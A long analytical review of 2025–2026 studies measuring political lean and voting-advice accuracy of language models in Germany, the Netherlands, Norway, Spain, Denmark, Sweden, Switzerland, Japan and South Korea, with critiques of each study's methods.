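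In this example, an invented voter cares most about immigration and has to choose between two invented parties, a moderate conservative one (A) and a far-right one (B). Higher numbers mean lower taxes, stricter immigration rules and priority for growth.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 7 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
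| Immigration | 10 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Climate | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| **Congruence** | | | | | **−13** | **−15** |

The rule recommends party A, although party B is closer on the issue that matters most to the voter. The margin is only two points, so small changes in the positions or the method could reverse the recommendation.

### Mostly the right side, often the wrong party

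Gemini chose the same party as the expert rule for about 68 percent of the voters. For just over half of the voters, it named a party with higher congruence than the one they had actually voted for. It named the party they had voted for in just over a third of cases, and one with lower congruence in just over 12 percent.

The average gain was 7.84 points of congruence, which is equivalent to moving about one and a half steps closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. People least interested in politics gained 43 percent more than those most interested, and the least educated gained 32 percent more than the most educated. Atkinson and Saproza see this as an advantage over voting advice applications, which mainly attract young, educated users who already follow politics.

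Gemini's errors favored the AfD. It recommended the party to 29 percent of the sample, while the expert rule did so for 19 to 20 percent. Just under 15 percent of the sample said they had voted for the AfD. Some AfD voters may have concealed their choice, as the authors note, but this cannot explain the gap between Gemini and the expert rule, since neither used the reported vote.

Gemini recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2 percent of voters, compared with 5 percent under the expert rule, and it hardly ever named the BSW. Its shares for the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens were close to those of the expert rule, but partly because some errors cancelled out. Gemini recommended the AfD to many voters whom the expert rule had matched with the CDU/CSU, and it recommended the CDU/CSU to others whom the rule had matched with the SPD.

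Apart from that shift away from the SPD, most errors replaced the expert rule's match with a party on the same side of the political spectrum. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people the rule had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP. Most of those it had matched with Die Linke were sent to the SPD, and a sizeable share of those it had matched with the BSW were sent to the AfD.

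Chance does not explain the pattern. When the researchers repeated the whole exercise, Gemini recommended the same party as before to 85 percent of the voters. The rest got different advice, but each party's total was practically identical, so Gemini over-recommended the AfD just as much.

This resembles the vacuum-cleaner effect in the Netherlands, except that the party that gained most on the right there, the PVV, was also the largest party on the right. In Germany, the CDU/CSU won 28.5 percent of the vote in 2025, well ahead of the AfD, yet Gemini directed the CDU/CSU's natural voters to the AfD.

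### Why the AfD gains and Die Linke loses

A left lean in the model cannot explain this result. *GermanPartiesQA* found a left lean in all the newer models it tested, and *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) found that models' own answers to the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements of 2025 agreed with left-wing parties more than 75 percent of the time on average, and much less with other parties. Such a lean in the advice would have made Gemini name the AfD too rarely and Die Linke too often, but it did the opposite. Neither study tested Gemini 3 Flash, so its lean might be different. But a model would need a strong lean to the right to produce these errors, and even that would not explain the flow from Die Linke to the SPD.

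Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may be better represented in the training data than Die Linke and the BSW because its rise attracted so much attention from journalists and academics. This is plausible for the BSW, which, like Tisza in Hungary, was a new party with a short record. But Die Linke has had its present name since 2007 and was in parliament for that whole time, so training data that include German news must contain a great deal about it. A lack of text also would not explain why the AfD took voters from the CDU/CSU, which has probably had even more coverage.

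The paper also proposes that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. A one-point difference would be enough to change the result for the invented voter. If Gemini placed party A at 7 on immigration instead of 8, A's congruence would fall from −13 to −18 and party B would win. Such an error is plausible, since GPT-4o was more accurate about the AfD's positions than about the CDU/CSU's in the knowledge tests.

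Gemini may instead be applying what political scientists call a directional rule, under which voters prefer a party that is clearly on their side of an issue, even if it goes further than they would. One version of the rule ignores the distance between voter and party. It multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint of the scale, which is 6 here, by the party's distance from the midpoint and by the importance of the issue. For the invented voter, party A gets (3 × 1 × 2) + (5 × 4 × 2) + (2 × 2 × 2) = 54 points, and party B, the more radical party, wins easily with 9 + 100 + 16 = 125.

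Both ideas explain the AfD's gains, but they fit the shift among left-wing voters poorly. Die Linke is further left than the SPD on taxes and spending and more open to immigration. If Gemini treated the SPD as more moderate than it is, or favored parties with stronger positions, left-wing voters should have moved from the SPD to Die Linke, but they moved from Die Linke to the SPD.

An explanation based on association fits both sides better, though nobody has tested it. In Japan, models seemed to choose the party most closely linked with an opinion, even when other parties shared it. In Germany, strict immigration policy is the AfD's best-known demand, climate protection is linked with the Greens, and social services are linked with the SPD at least as much as with Die Linke. A model that took a voter's strongest opinion and named the party best known for it would therefore recommend the AfD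 too often and Die Linke rarely. The BSW would do worst, because its positions, taken one at a time, are more closely linked with either the SPD or the AfD. The model would split the BSW's natural voters between those two parties, and models did send a sizeable share of them to the AfD.

This would be a data-coverage explanation, though it depends more on what the training text says about a party than on how much text there is. Researchers could easily test it by asking Gemini to place all seven parties on the three scales and putting its answers into the congruence formula. If the result for the AfD was again 29 percent, the error would come from how Gemini places the parties. If the result fell back to about 20 percent, the error would come from how Gemini compares parties with voters. Researchers could also check this by giving Gemini the experts' positions in the prompt.

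Retrieval probably explains little in this study, because the prompt did not ask for a web search and the task was to complete a table. It may matter more for chatbots that search. For *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* ("Most AIs give sound and balanced policy recommendations"), Fratzscher (2026), of the economic research institute DIW Berlin, asked five chatbots to judge possible future governments of Germany and of the state of Saxony-Anhalt. SuperGrok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated the AfD as the most effective choice on almost half of the economic and social indicators and relied mostly on sources from the AfD itself. The other four chatbots reached very different conclusions. Fratzscher takes this as a sign of conscious and perhaps intentional distortion. The reliance on AfD sources fits that reading but does not prove it, because, as in Japan,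 the verdict may have come first and shaped the choice of sources.

### How much three issues can show

The comparison between Gemini 3 Flash and the expert rule is fair in that both used the same three opinions. It is good evidence that Gemini, given these opinions in this form, names the AfD more often than a distance rule would, but weaker evidence of how often Gemini recommends the AfD to Germans who ask for advice.

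Immigration was one of only three issues, and it is the one that most clearly separates the AfD from the other parties. A voter who wants strict limits on immigration might also care about pensions, rents, the minimum wage or the war in Ukraine. It is hard to predict how using 38 statements instead of three would have changed the results. Immigration would have weighed less, and Gemini might have found more reasons to choose the CDU/CSU, but it might also have made more mistakes because it would have needed to know the parties' positions on many more subjects.

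The same narrowness affects the baseline. The expert rule recommended Die Linke to 5 percent of voters, although the party won 8.8 percent in the election. People who had voted for Die Linke or the BSW would have gained the most congruence by switching to Gemini's choice. Many of them were therefore closer to a different party on these three issues and presumably voted for other reasons. So, as Atkinson and Saproza say, the finding that Gemini improved the match for half of the voters doesn't mean that half of them had voted against their interests.

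Their data do not fully support their conclusion that Gemini can broadly replicate a tool such as the Wahl-O-Mat. They did not compare its advice with the Wahl-O-Mat's, and their rule differs from the Wahl-O-Mat's in the number of issues, the answer scale, the weights and the source of the party positions. They cite research in which matches based on expert surveys correlated with those of voting advice applications, but correlated methods can still rank different parties first in close cases.

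The set-up may also have affected the results. Gemini handled 20 voters at once and returned only a party name for each, which could encourage shortcuts that it would not take with a single user who described their views in words. As in Hungary, a count of matches also treats choosing a party that fits almost as well as the best one the same as choosing one that fits badly. For the invented voter, choosing party B would lower congruence by only two points on a scale that runs down to −150. Publishing the average congruence that the additional AfD voters lost would show whether Gemini was breaking near-ties in the AfD's favour or sending people to a party far from their views.

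## Where models place themselves among parties in six European countries

In Germany, most models leaned left in their own answers, yet Gemini recommended the AfD to too many voters. A model's voting advice is therefore a poor guide to its own lean. Researchers measure that lean by asking the model to take positions and comparing them with those of parties. Studies from 2026 did this in the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland, and their findings range from a consistent left lean to no clear preference.

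### Voting on real motions

The largest test, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026), uses records from three parliaments. It covers 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024 with the votes of 15 parties (PoliBiasNL), 10,584 Norwegian motions from 2018 to 2024 with the votes of nine parties (PoliBiasNO), and 2,480 Spanish motions from 2016 to 2025 with the votes of ten parties (PoliBiasES).

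Parties use motions to ask the government to do something or to state a view. Voting advice applications usually have between 20 and 65 hand-picked statements. Chen and colleagues instead used all the motions from a period, so their own choice of topics could not bias the result. But parties choose which motions to table, and opposition parties have more reason to table them than governing parties do.

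The researchers removed each motion's title and its list of reasons, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes an action. They told the model to answer only with a vote for or against the motion. In the Spanish test, the model could also abstain. Agreement with a party is the percentage of motions on which the model and the party voted the same way.

The study tested eight general models, all small or several years old, and two models built for Norwegian and Spanish. The table shows how much the general models agreed with three parties per country. The Dutch parties are the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, the centre-right VVD and the far-right PVV. The Norwegian parties are the far-left Red Party, Labour and the Conservatives, and the Spanish parties are the Socialists (PSOE), the conservative People's Party (PP) and the far-right Vox.

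| Agreement (%) | GL-PvdA | VVD | PVV | Red | Labour | Conservatives | PSOE | PP | Vox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 41 | 55 | 72 | 35 | 24 | 59 | 41 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 40 | 54 | 71 | 36 | 25 | 59 | 41 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70 | 51 | 53 | 64 | 44 | 37 | 40 | 31 | 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60 | 51 | 51 | 68 | 37 | 28 | 52 | 37 | 16 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 71 | 38 | 57 | 67 | 38 | 29 | 49 | 37 | 21 |
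| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 42 | 54 | 71 | 37 | 27 | 5 | 7 | 46 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 59 | 56 | 49 | 46 | 53 | 54 | 8 | 10 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 41 | 46 | 36 | 61 | 67 | 59 | 41 | 11 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models consistently resemble left-wing and centre-left parties and differ sharply from those on the right. Most results in the table fit that conclusion, but Mistral in Norway, and Gemma and Falcon in Spain, show the opposite pattern.

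### From votes to a place on the map

Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on two scales from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. One is the economic left–right scale. The other, GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian positions to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones.

Every party in the data has votes on many motions, and nearly all have two scores from experts. The researchers used partial least squares regression to find combinations of motions on which votes vary with the expert scores, and to build a formula that predicts the scores from the votes. To check the formula, they left out one party at a time and predicted its scores. The predictions accounted for between 81 and 97 percent of the variation between parties. The researchers then applied the same formula to each model's votes to estimate its scores.

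On the Dutch map, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 out of 10 on the economic scale, in the same band as D66, GroenLinks-PvdA and the pro-European party Volt. On social questions, measured by the GAL–TAN scale, their Dutch votes put them near the middle at 5 to 6, closer to the Christian Democrats than to those three parties, which scored 1 to 2. In Norway the models were further left, near Labour, the Greens and the two parties to Labour's left. In Spain their positions formed a diagonal line nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts.

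### A habit of voting yes

A model that votes yes to nearly everything will agree most with the parties that do the same. Suppose a program supports 95 percent of motions without reading them. It will agree with a party that supports 75 percent of them on

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5 percent

of votes. With a party that supports only 25 percent, the figure is 27.5 percent. Neither party's politics enters the calculation. Governing parties tend to reject the opposition's motions, so this program would look like a supporter of the opposition.

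Chen and colleagues did not compare the models with a program of this kind, but their charts are detailed enough to test the objection, and they show that it explains a lot of the results.

In Norway, seven of the nine models agreed most with the Red Party, the Greens and the Socialist Left, the only three of the nine parties that were never in government between 2018 and 2024. GPT-4o Mini agreed with Labour, a centre-left party that governed from 2021, on 35 percent of motions. It agreed equally often with the Liberals, who had governed with the Conservatives, though a left-leaning model should have been closer to Labour.

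Mistral's Norwegian results are nearly the opposite of GPT-4o Mini's. For each of the nine parties, the two models' figures add up to between 91 and 109 percent. If one model always voted yes and the other always voted no, their figures would add up to exactly 100 percent. It is much more likely that Mistral tended to vote no in Norwegian than that it was conservative in Norway and left-wing in the Netherlands.

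Models also had low agreement with Dutch coalition parties. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the farmers' party BBB on 69 percent of motions and with the orthodox Protestant SGP on 61 percent, but with the social-liberal D66 on only 51 percent. For most of the period, D66 governed with the VVD, the CDA and ChristenUnie, while BBB and the SGP were outside the coalition. The paper's text names the PVV and another far-right party, Forum for Democracy, as the parties with the lowest agreement, but its chart shows that five of the eight models agreed least with the VVD, which led the coalition.

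The Spanish data give the clearest evidence. GPT-3.5 and Mistral come from different companies, yet their agreement with each of the ten parties differs by at most 0.2 points, as one would expect if both had voted yes almost every time. Another chart shows what percentage of Mistral's rejections turned into support when the researchers named a party. Every percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth, so Mistral had probably failed to support only 15 of the 2,480 motions. Gemma and Falcon, which agreed most with Vox, seem to have mostly voted no, although Gemma had looked as left-wing as GPT-4o Mini in the Dutch test.

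This tendency could also explain the diagonal line on the Spanish map. The formula is linear, so models that voted yes or no regardless of content, and differed only in how often they voted yes, would fall on a straight line.

Falcon's Dutch votes seem fairly balanced between yes and no, since it agreed about equally with the VVD (56 percent) and the left-wing Socialist Party (54 percent). It still agreed more with GroenLinks-PvdA and Volt (59 percent each) than with the PVV (49 percent) or Forum for Democracy (46 percent). This suggests some lean away from the far right, but the difference is modest and comes from one small model.

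Researchers could remove most of the problem by calculating a model's agreement separately for the motions a party supported and those it opposed, then averaging the two. A program that always votes yes would get 100 percent on the first group and zero on the second, so it would score 50 percent with every party.

Chen and colleagues tested other wordings of the instructions in Dutch and Norwegian, such as "support" and "oppose" instead of "for" and "against". Individual votes by the smaller models sometimes changed, but the larger patterns held. None of these variants turned a motion into its opposite, so a model that voted yes every time would also look very stable in this test.

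### The same motion under another party's name

The benchmark's second test is less vulnerable to this objection. Chen and colleagues gave the models each motion again, attributing it to each party in the parliament in turn. The motion's text stayed the same, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain why one party's name lowers support more than another's.

They define an Entity Bias Index as

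index = 100 × (votes that changed to yes − votes that changed to no) / all motions.

If naming a party changed 30 of 1,000 votes from no to yes and 150 from yes to no, the party's index would be −12. The paper's charts show the two directions separately, apparently as a share of the votes that could change in that direction. The next table gives the share of yes votes that changed to no for three of the models.

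| Party named as sponsor | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroenLinks-PvdA (Netherlands, left) | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| VVD (Netherlands, centre-right) | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| JA21 (Netherlands, right) | 6% | 6% | 55% |
| PVV (Netherlands, far right) | 21% | 53% | 49% |
| Labour (Norway, centre-left) | 1% | 4% | 23% |
| Conservatives (Norway, centre-right) | 3% | 3% | 39% |
| Progress Party (Norway, right-wing populist) | 4% | 15% | 54% |
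| PSOE (Spain, centre-left) | 9% | 13% | 42% |
| PP (Spain, conservative) | 22% | 22% | 57% |
| Vox (Spain, far right) | 53% | 57% | 74% |

Naming a far-right party reduced the models' support the most. This is the benchmark's best evidence of bias against particular parties, though the bias isn't uniform. Chen and colleagues write that GPT-4o Mini was strongly biased against right-wing parties in all three countries, but its figures for Norway are tiny. In Spain, it withdrew support from the CUP, a far-left Catalan separatist party, about as often (21 percent) as from the PP.

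The two GPT models barely reacted to JA21, which was founded in December 2020. Perhaps their training data contained too little about the party for them to learn its reputation. That would explain why it escaped the bias against better-known parties on the right.

A drop in support may also reflect what the sponsor's name suggests about a vague motion's likely effect in practice, rather than prejudice. A call to "review" asylum rules means something different when it comes from the Greens than when it comes from the PVV. The test also assigned motions to parties that would never have tabled them, and nobody knows how a model handles such a mismatch.

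### Denmark: a lean that did not predict the advice

In Denmark, researchers measured both the models' own positions and their voting advice. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release about work by Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues, describes tests from February and March 2026 on models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers asked the models for their positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, voting advice applications that match users with individual candidates. They then placed the models on an economic left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale.

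All the models came out at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. When asked which party fictitious voters based on real candidates' answers should choose, chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

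The extra recommendations went to a party on the far left, one in the centre and one on the free-market right. If the models had steered voters towards their own views, the Social Democrats and The Alternative should have gained instead. As with the Dutch advice, a single left–right average could hide most of this pattern.

The chatbots may favour certain parties because they are easy to tell apart from their neighbours. Liberal Alliance has the sharpest economic profile on the right, where Venstre, the Conservatives and the Denmark Democrats overlap, and the Moderates are the party most closely identified with the centre. This explanation is more likely than party age, which does not fit the pattern. The Moderates and the Denmark Democrats were both new in 2022, but the chatbots favoured the Moderates and neglected the Denmark Democrats. Nor did they favour Venstre, which dates from 1870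 and has supplied many prime ministers. Brandl adds that most chatbots learn mainly from English-language text and may not know Danish politics well, which could be another source of error.

The Danish profiles are more realistic than the Hungarian and Dutch ones because they are based on real candidates, who sometimes disagree with their own party. But these candidates are still politicians, and their opinions are probably more consistent with one another than most voters' opinions are.

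### Sweden: what the models write when asked to help

People often ask chatbots to write something, but rarely to vote on a motion. Before Sweden's election of 13 September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing requests: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest and Grok 4.3.

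The study took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications and added ten of its own. It combined these with 77 writing tasks adapted from real users' requests, such as a speech, a policy brief or an Instagram caption. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. This made 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 across six models. The models returned 146,350 usable texts.

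Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text. A text that gave only arguments in favour scored 2, one mostly in favour 1, a balanced one 0, one mostly against −1 and one entirely against −2. A model's position on an issue is the average over the neutral prompts, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, and refused three times. Its position is

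(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

The voting advice applications gave the parties' positions as −2, −1, 1 or 2. The Moderates were at −2 on this issue, so the distance between them and Grok was 1.54. The next table shows the average distance over the 97 proposals, with the most left-wing party at the top. A smaller number means a closer match.

| Party | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Mistral | GPT | Grok |
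|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
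| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was practically as close to the conservative Moderates. No difference between two parties was statistically significant for any model after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. In a Chalmers University of Technology press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models cannot be said to support any party and often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

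The scoring method may explain part of that result. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue. Its distance from a party would be 1 on each issue where the party answered mildly and 2 where it answered strongly, whichever side the party took, so the closest party would be the one with the mildest answers. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Its closeness to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party may result more from those parties' cautious answers to questionnaires than from its own opinions.

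The other models wrote more one-sided texts and again tended to agree with the proposal. On neutral prompts, most of Grok's texts were entirely in favour on 50 issues, compared with 38 issues for DeepSeek, 31 for Mistral, 27 for Gemini and 21 for Claude. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue, although the list included leaving the EU, leaving NATO and banning all pornography. The models were able to argue against proposals, since 97 to 99 percent of their texts did so when the prompt called the proposal a bad idea.

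The "neutral" prompts may have encouraged agreement. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a prompt for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, wording that already favors one side. They warn that support for a proposal is not the same as a left or right lean, because some proposals come from the left and others from the right.

### Grok as the exception

The models other than Grok supported a progressive proposal about gender and a conservative one almost equally. They averaged +0.83 on the third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, Sweden's law on changing one's legal gender, which the Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats wanted to abolish. A tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposed explains these answers better than ideology does.

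Grok scored −0.46 on the first and +1.92 on the second, which is the conservative side both times. It also stood apart on migration and crime:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Deport foreigners at once even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
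| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

All six of these proposals are strict, so a stronger tendency to agree could have raised Grok's scores even without a conservative lean. The third-gender result counts against that explanation, as do the distances: Grok was further than any other model from the Left Party and the Greens, and closest to the Sweden Democrats. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this in the press release from Chalmers University of Technology to Elon Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own views. The study measured only what Grok wrote, so testing where a lean comes from would require other methods.

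Bruinsma and colleagues set aside 540 texts for two human coders to check the labels, but had not finished this comparison when they published. They also sent each prompt as a separate request, without the history a regular user's chatbot would have.

### Switzerland: a questionnaire and a ballot

The evidence that a model's political lean depends on the task comes mainly from Switzerland, where Barmettler ran two tests and some models took both. In the first, 66 models answered 67 questions from the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. In the second, nine leading models were given the summaries from the government's official booklets for 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and had to vote yes or no on each. Gemini refused almost every time, which left eight models.

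The models' answers to the questionnaire followed the familiar pattern, with agreement usually highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. For each of the eight models, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between a party's left-right position and the model's agreement with it. The average was −0.77, where −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right.

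For the referendums, Barmettler compared the models' votes with the parties' official recommendations, and the average correlation became +0.34. Most models were closest to the Centre party and the free-market FDP. On the questionnaire, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned in the referendums.

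Two models voted no almost regardless of the subject. Grok 4.20 supported 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large supported 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 percent. Barmettler calls this aversion to change and proposes it as a broader explanation for the shift. Left-wing parties recommend yes more often, so a model that becomes more sceptical when given a specific bill moves away from them without moving right on any issue, which is the reverse of the Norwegian problem.

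It can't be the whole explanation, because the other six models supported between 45 and 65 percent of the proposals, and most of them also moved towards the centre. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but hesitate over concrete policies with costs. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two tests also differed in their subjects, answer options and benchmarks for the parties. Smartvote also asks about at least one concrete policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

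The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority vote in 47 of 48 Swiss referendums. A model that repeated the results would agree most with whichever party had been on the winning side most often, which in Swiss referendums is usually a party of the centre, so memory could have produced the shift to the centre. Barmettler disagrees, arguing that knowing a result does not determine which party a model agrees with. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but the two models with enough such votes to examine closely had only eight each. Testing models on future referendums would settle whether memory explains the shift.

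### Why the verdicts differ

A few comparisons are close enough to show how the task affects the results. The Swedish and Swiss studies used the same version of Mistral Large. In Swedish, it wrote mainly one-sided support on 31 proposals and mainly opposition on none. In German, it voted against 83 percent of the referendums. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of how readily the model agrees.

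Language is part of that difference. Barmettler asked the referendum questions again in Switzerland's four national languages, using the government's own translations. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98 percent of the referendums, and Claude did so on 94 percent. For Mistral and Llama, results in one language are a poor guide to results in another. Mistral gave the same answer in all four on only half of the referendums. Its share of yes votes was 17 percent in German and 82 percent in Romansh, although it refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions. Llama voted yes on 54 percent of the proposals in French and 94 percent in Italian.

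The effect of the country is harder to isolate, because the language, the parties and the agenda change with it. Bruinsma and colleagues note that models leaned towards the Democrats in a similar American writing test. They suggest that the same kind of text falls near the middle in Sweden because Swedish politics is further left on taxes and welfare. That is plausible, but the parliamentary benchmarks show that the country also affects results through how often each party had to defend a government.

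Differences between models are clearest when everything else is equal, as with Grok in Sweden. Comparisons across studies are much weaker because Chen and colleagues tested small or old models, while the Swedish and Swiss referendum tests used leading models of 2026. Newer models may be more balanced, but when Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on Smartvote, six had moved in each direction.

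The parliamentary benchmark also shifts models that tend to agree toward the party that votes yes most often, and the Swedish distance shifts models that tend to stay neutral toward the party with the mildest answers. Researchers could measure both effects by scoring a program that always answers yes and another that always answers neutrally, and reporting the results next to those of the real models.

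## Beyond Europe: ranking parties, placing them on a scale and simulating voters

Researchers in Europe can score models against voting advice applications, expert surveys and parliamentary records. Researchers elsewhere often have less to compare models with. Tests in Japan and South Korea have used coded manifestos, another in South Korea used election results, and one in Brazil used a legal ban on voting advice. The best available test on India had no answer key. The kind of asymmetry a test can detect depends largely on what the model is compared with.

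### Which party, and how much

Attia and Chudziak tested whether models know how much parties emphasise an issue by checking their answers against the Manifesto Project's percentages. For Japan they used the 2021 manifestos of the LDP, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and the JCP. For South Korea they used the 2020 manifestos of the Democratic Party, the conservative United Future Party, the left-wing Justice Party and the centrist People Party. The ten issues included the military, environmental protection and market regulation.

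Seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered in English without web search. In the ordering task, they were given the names of a country's four parties and had to pick which put the most and the least emphasis on an issue. In the placement task, they were given one party and had to classify the issue as a core priority, a moderate focus, a minor mention or not really addressed. Attia and Chudziak scored the placements against the issue's share of the party's manifesto, using four bands: more than 10 percent, 5 to 10 percent, 1 to 5 percent, and less than 1 percent. The table leaves out "Economic Goals", whose name is misleading.

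| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party in the right band | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one band of the right one | 58.8% | 80.7% |

A constant answer means naming the same party every time or giving every party the same level. Answering "not really addressed" every time would have placed parties more accurately than any of the seven models did.

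The models' lead in the ordering task is smaller than it looks, because the fixed guess that scores 22.2 percent uses one party for both countries and is always wrong in one of them. It is right on four of the 18 questions (nine issues in two countries), and the percentages imply that no party came first more often. With nine issues and four parties, some party must come first at least three times in each country. A fairer baseline of one fixed guess per country would therefore be right on seven or eight questions, or 39 to 44 percent. The models still did better than that, but by a modest margin and on only 18 different questions.

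In the placement task, most errors overstated how much a party emphasized an issue. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority 72 percent of the time, although this was correct for only 34 percent of the items. Because they overstated the emphasis of all parties in a similar way, their placements often still put the parties in the right order. Ranking the parties by these placements was about as accurate as having the models compare the parties directly, though Attia and Chudziak could check this in only 36 cases.

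### What the models were missing

The researchers then put the correct levels for all four parties into the prompt, and placement accuracy rose to 95.6 percent. The scale and scoring had not changed, so the models could understand the question and use the four levels. This suggests they had lacked the facts, which fits how people write about parties, often comparing them but rarely giving manifesto percentages.

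The result is weaker evidence than the jump in accuracy suggests, because the models only had to copy the answer from the prompt. As Attia and Chudziak acknowledge, a model might estimate a party's emphasis fairly well but choose the wrong label on this scale. A party that devotes 4 percent of its manifesto to defence falls in the "minor" band, but a well-informed journalist might call defence a moderate priority. Giving the models the percentage ranges, but not the answers, would show how much of the error comes from the labels.

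Models also differed in how often they declined to answer. The prompt told them to say so if they were not confident, and Claude Sonnet did this on 54 percent of the placement questions, while most of the others rarely did. Claude was right on about 45 percent of the questions it answered. It may have skipped the harder ones, but a voter would still be better served by a model that declines questions it would probably get wrong.

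Attia and Chudziak left out minor parties so that models' poor knowledge of them would not distort the comparison between ordering and placement. The data-coverage explanation predicts the most errors for those parties, so these scores are probably close to a best case. The researchers describe the parties they kept as the four largest in each country, but they included the JCP and left out Japan Innovation, which won about four times as many seats in 2021.

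Emphasis is also different from stance. Two parties can each devote 8 percent of their manifestos to the environment, with one promising a carbon tax and the other subsidies for electric cars. They would get the same score, which wouldn't help a voter who opposes the tax choose between them. So a model's performance on this test may not reflect the quality of its voting advice.

### Simulated voters in South Korea

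*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) had models play South Korean voters and compared their choices with the official results of six elections between 2017 and 2025. This tests a model's predictions of how people vote, rather than its knowledge of manifestos or the opinions it gives as its own.

Kang drew 5,000 imaginary voters from 2020 census data on age, sex, province, education and marital status, and used a social survey of people with similar backgrounds to assign each a likely political orientation. That survey divides Koreans roughly into thirds, so Kang reassigned some voters to match Gallup Korea's long-term figures of 26 percent conservative, 48 percent moderate and 26 percent progressive. The main model, Qwen3-30B from the Chinese company Alibaba, read each voter's profile and a description of the election in Korean,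 then returned a vote with a short reason. Kang repeated the simulations with EXAONE 4.0, from the Korean company LG, and with small versions of Llama and DeepSeek.

In the first set-up, 97 percent of moderates voted for progressive candidates. Even if every conservative voted for the other side, this would give the progressives

0.48 × 0.97 + 0.26 = 73 percent

of the vote. The Democratic Party, South Korea's main progressive party, never won more than 50.5 percent in the presidential and parliamentary elections that Kang simulated.

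Kang then rewrote the prompt. The new profiles specified which parties conservatives and progressives tended to like, and described moderates as having voted for both camps and judging candidates on their merits. Kang also instructed the model to stay true to the voter's orientation and not to answer from an AI's perspective.

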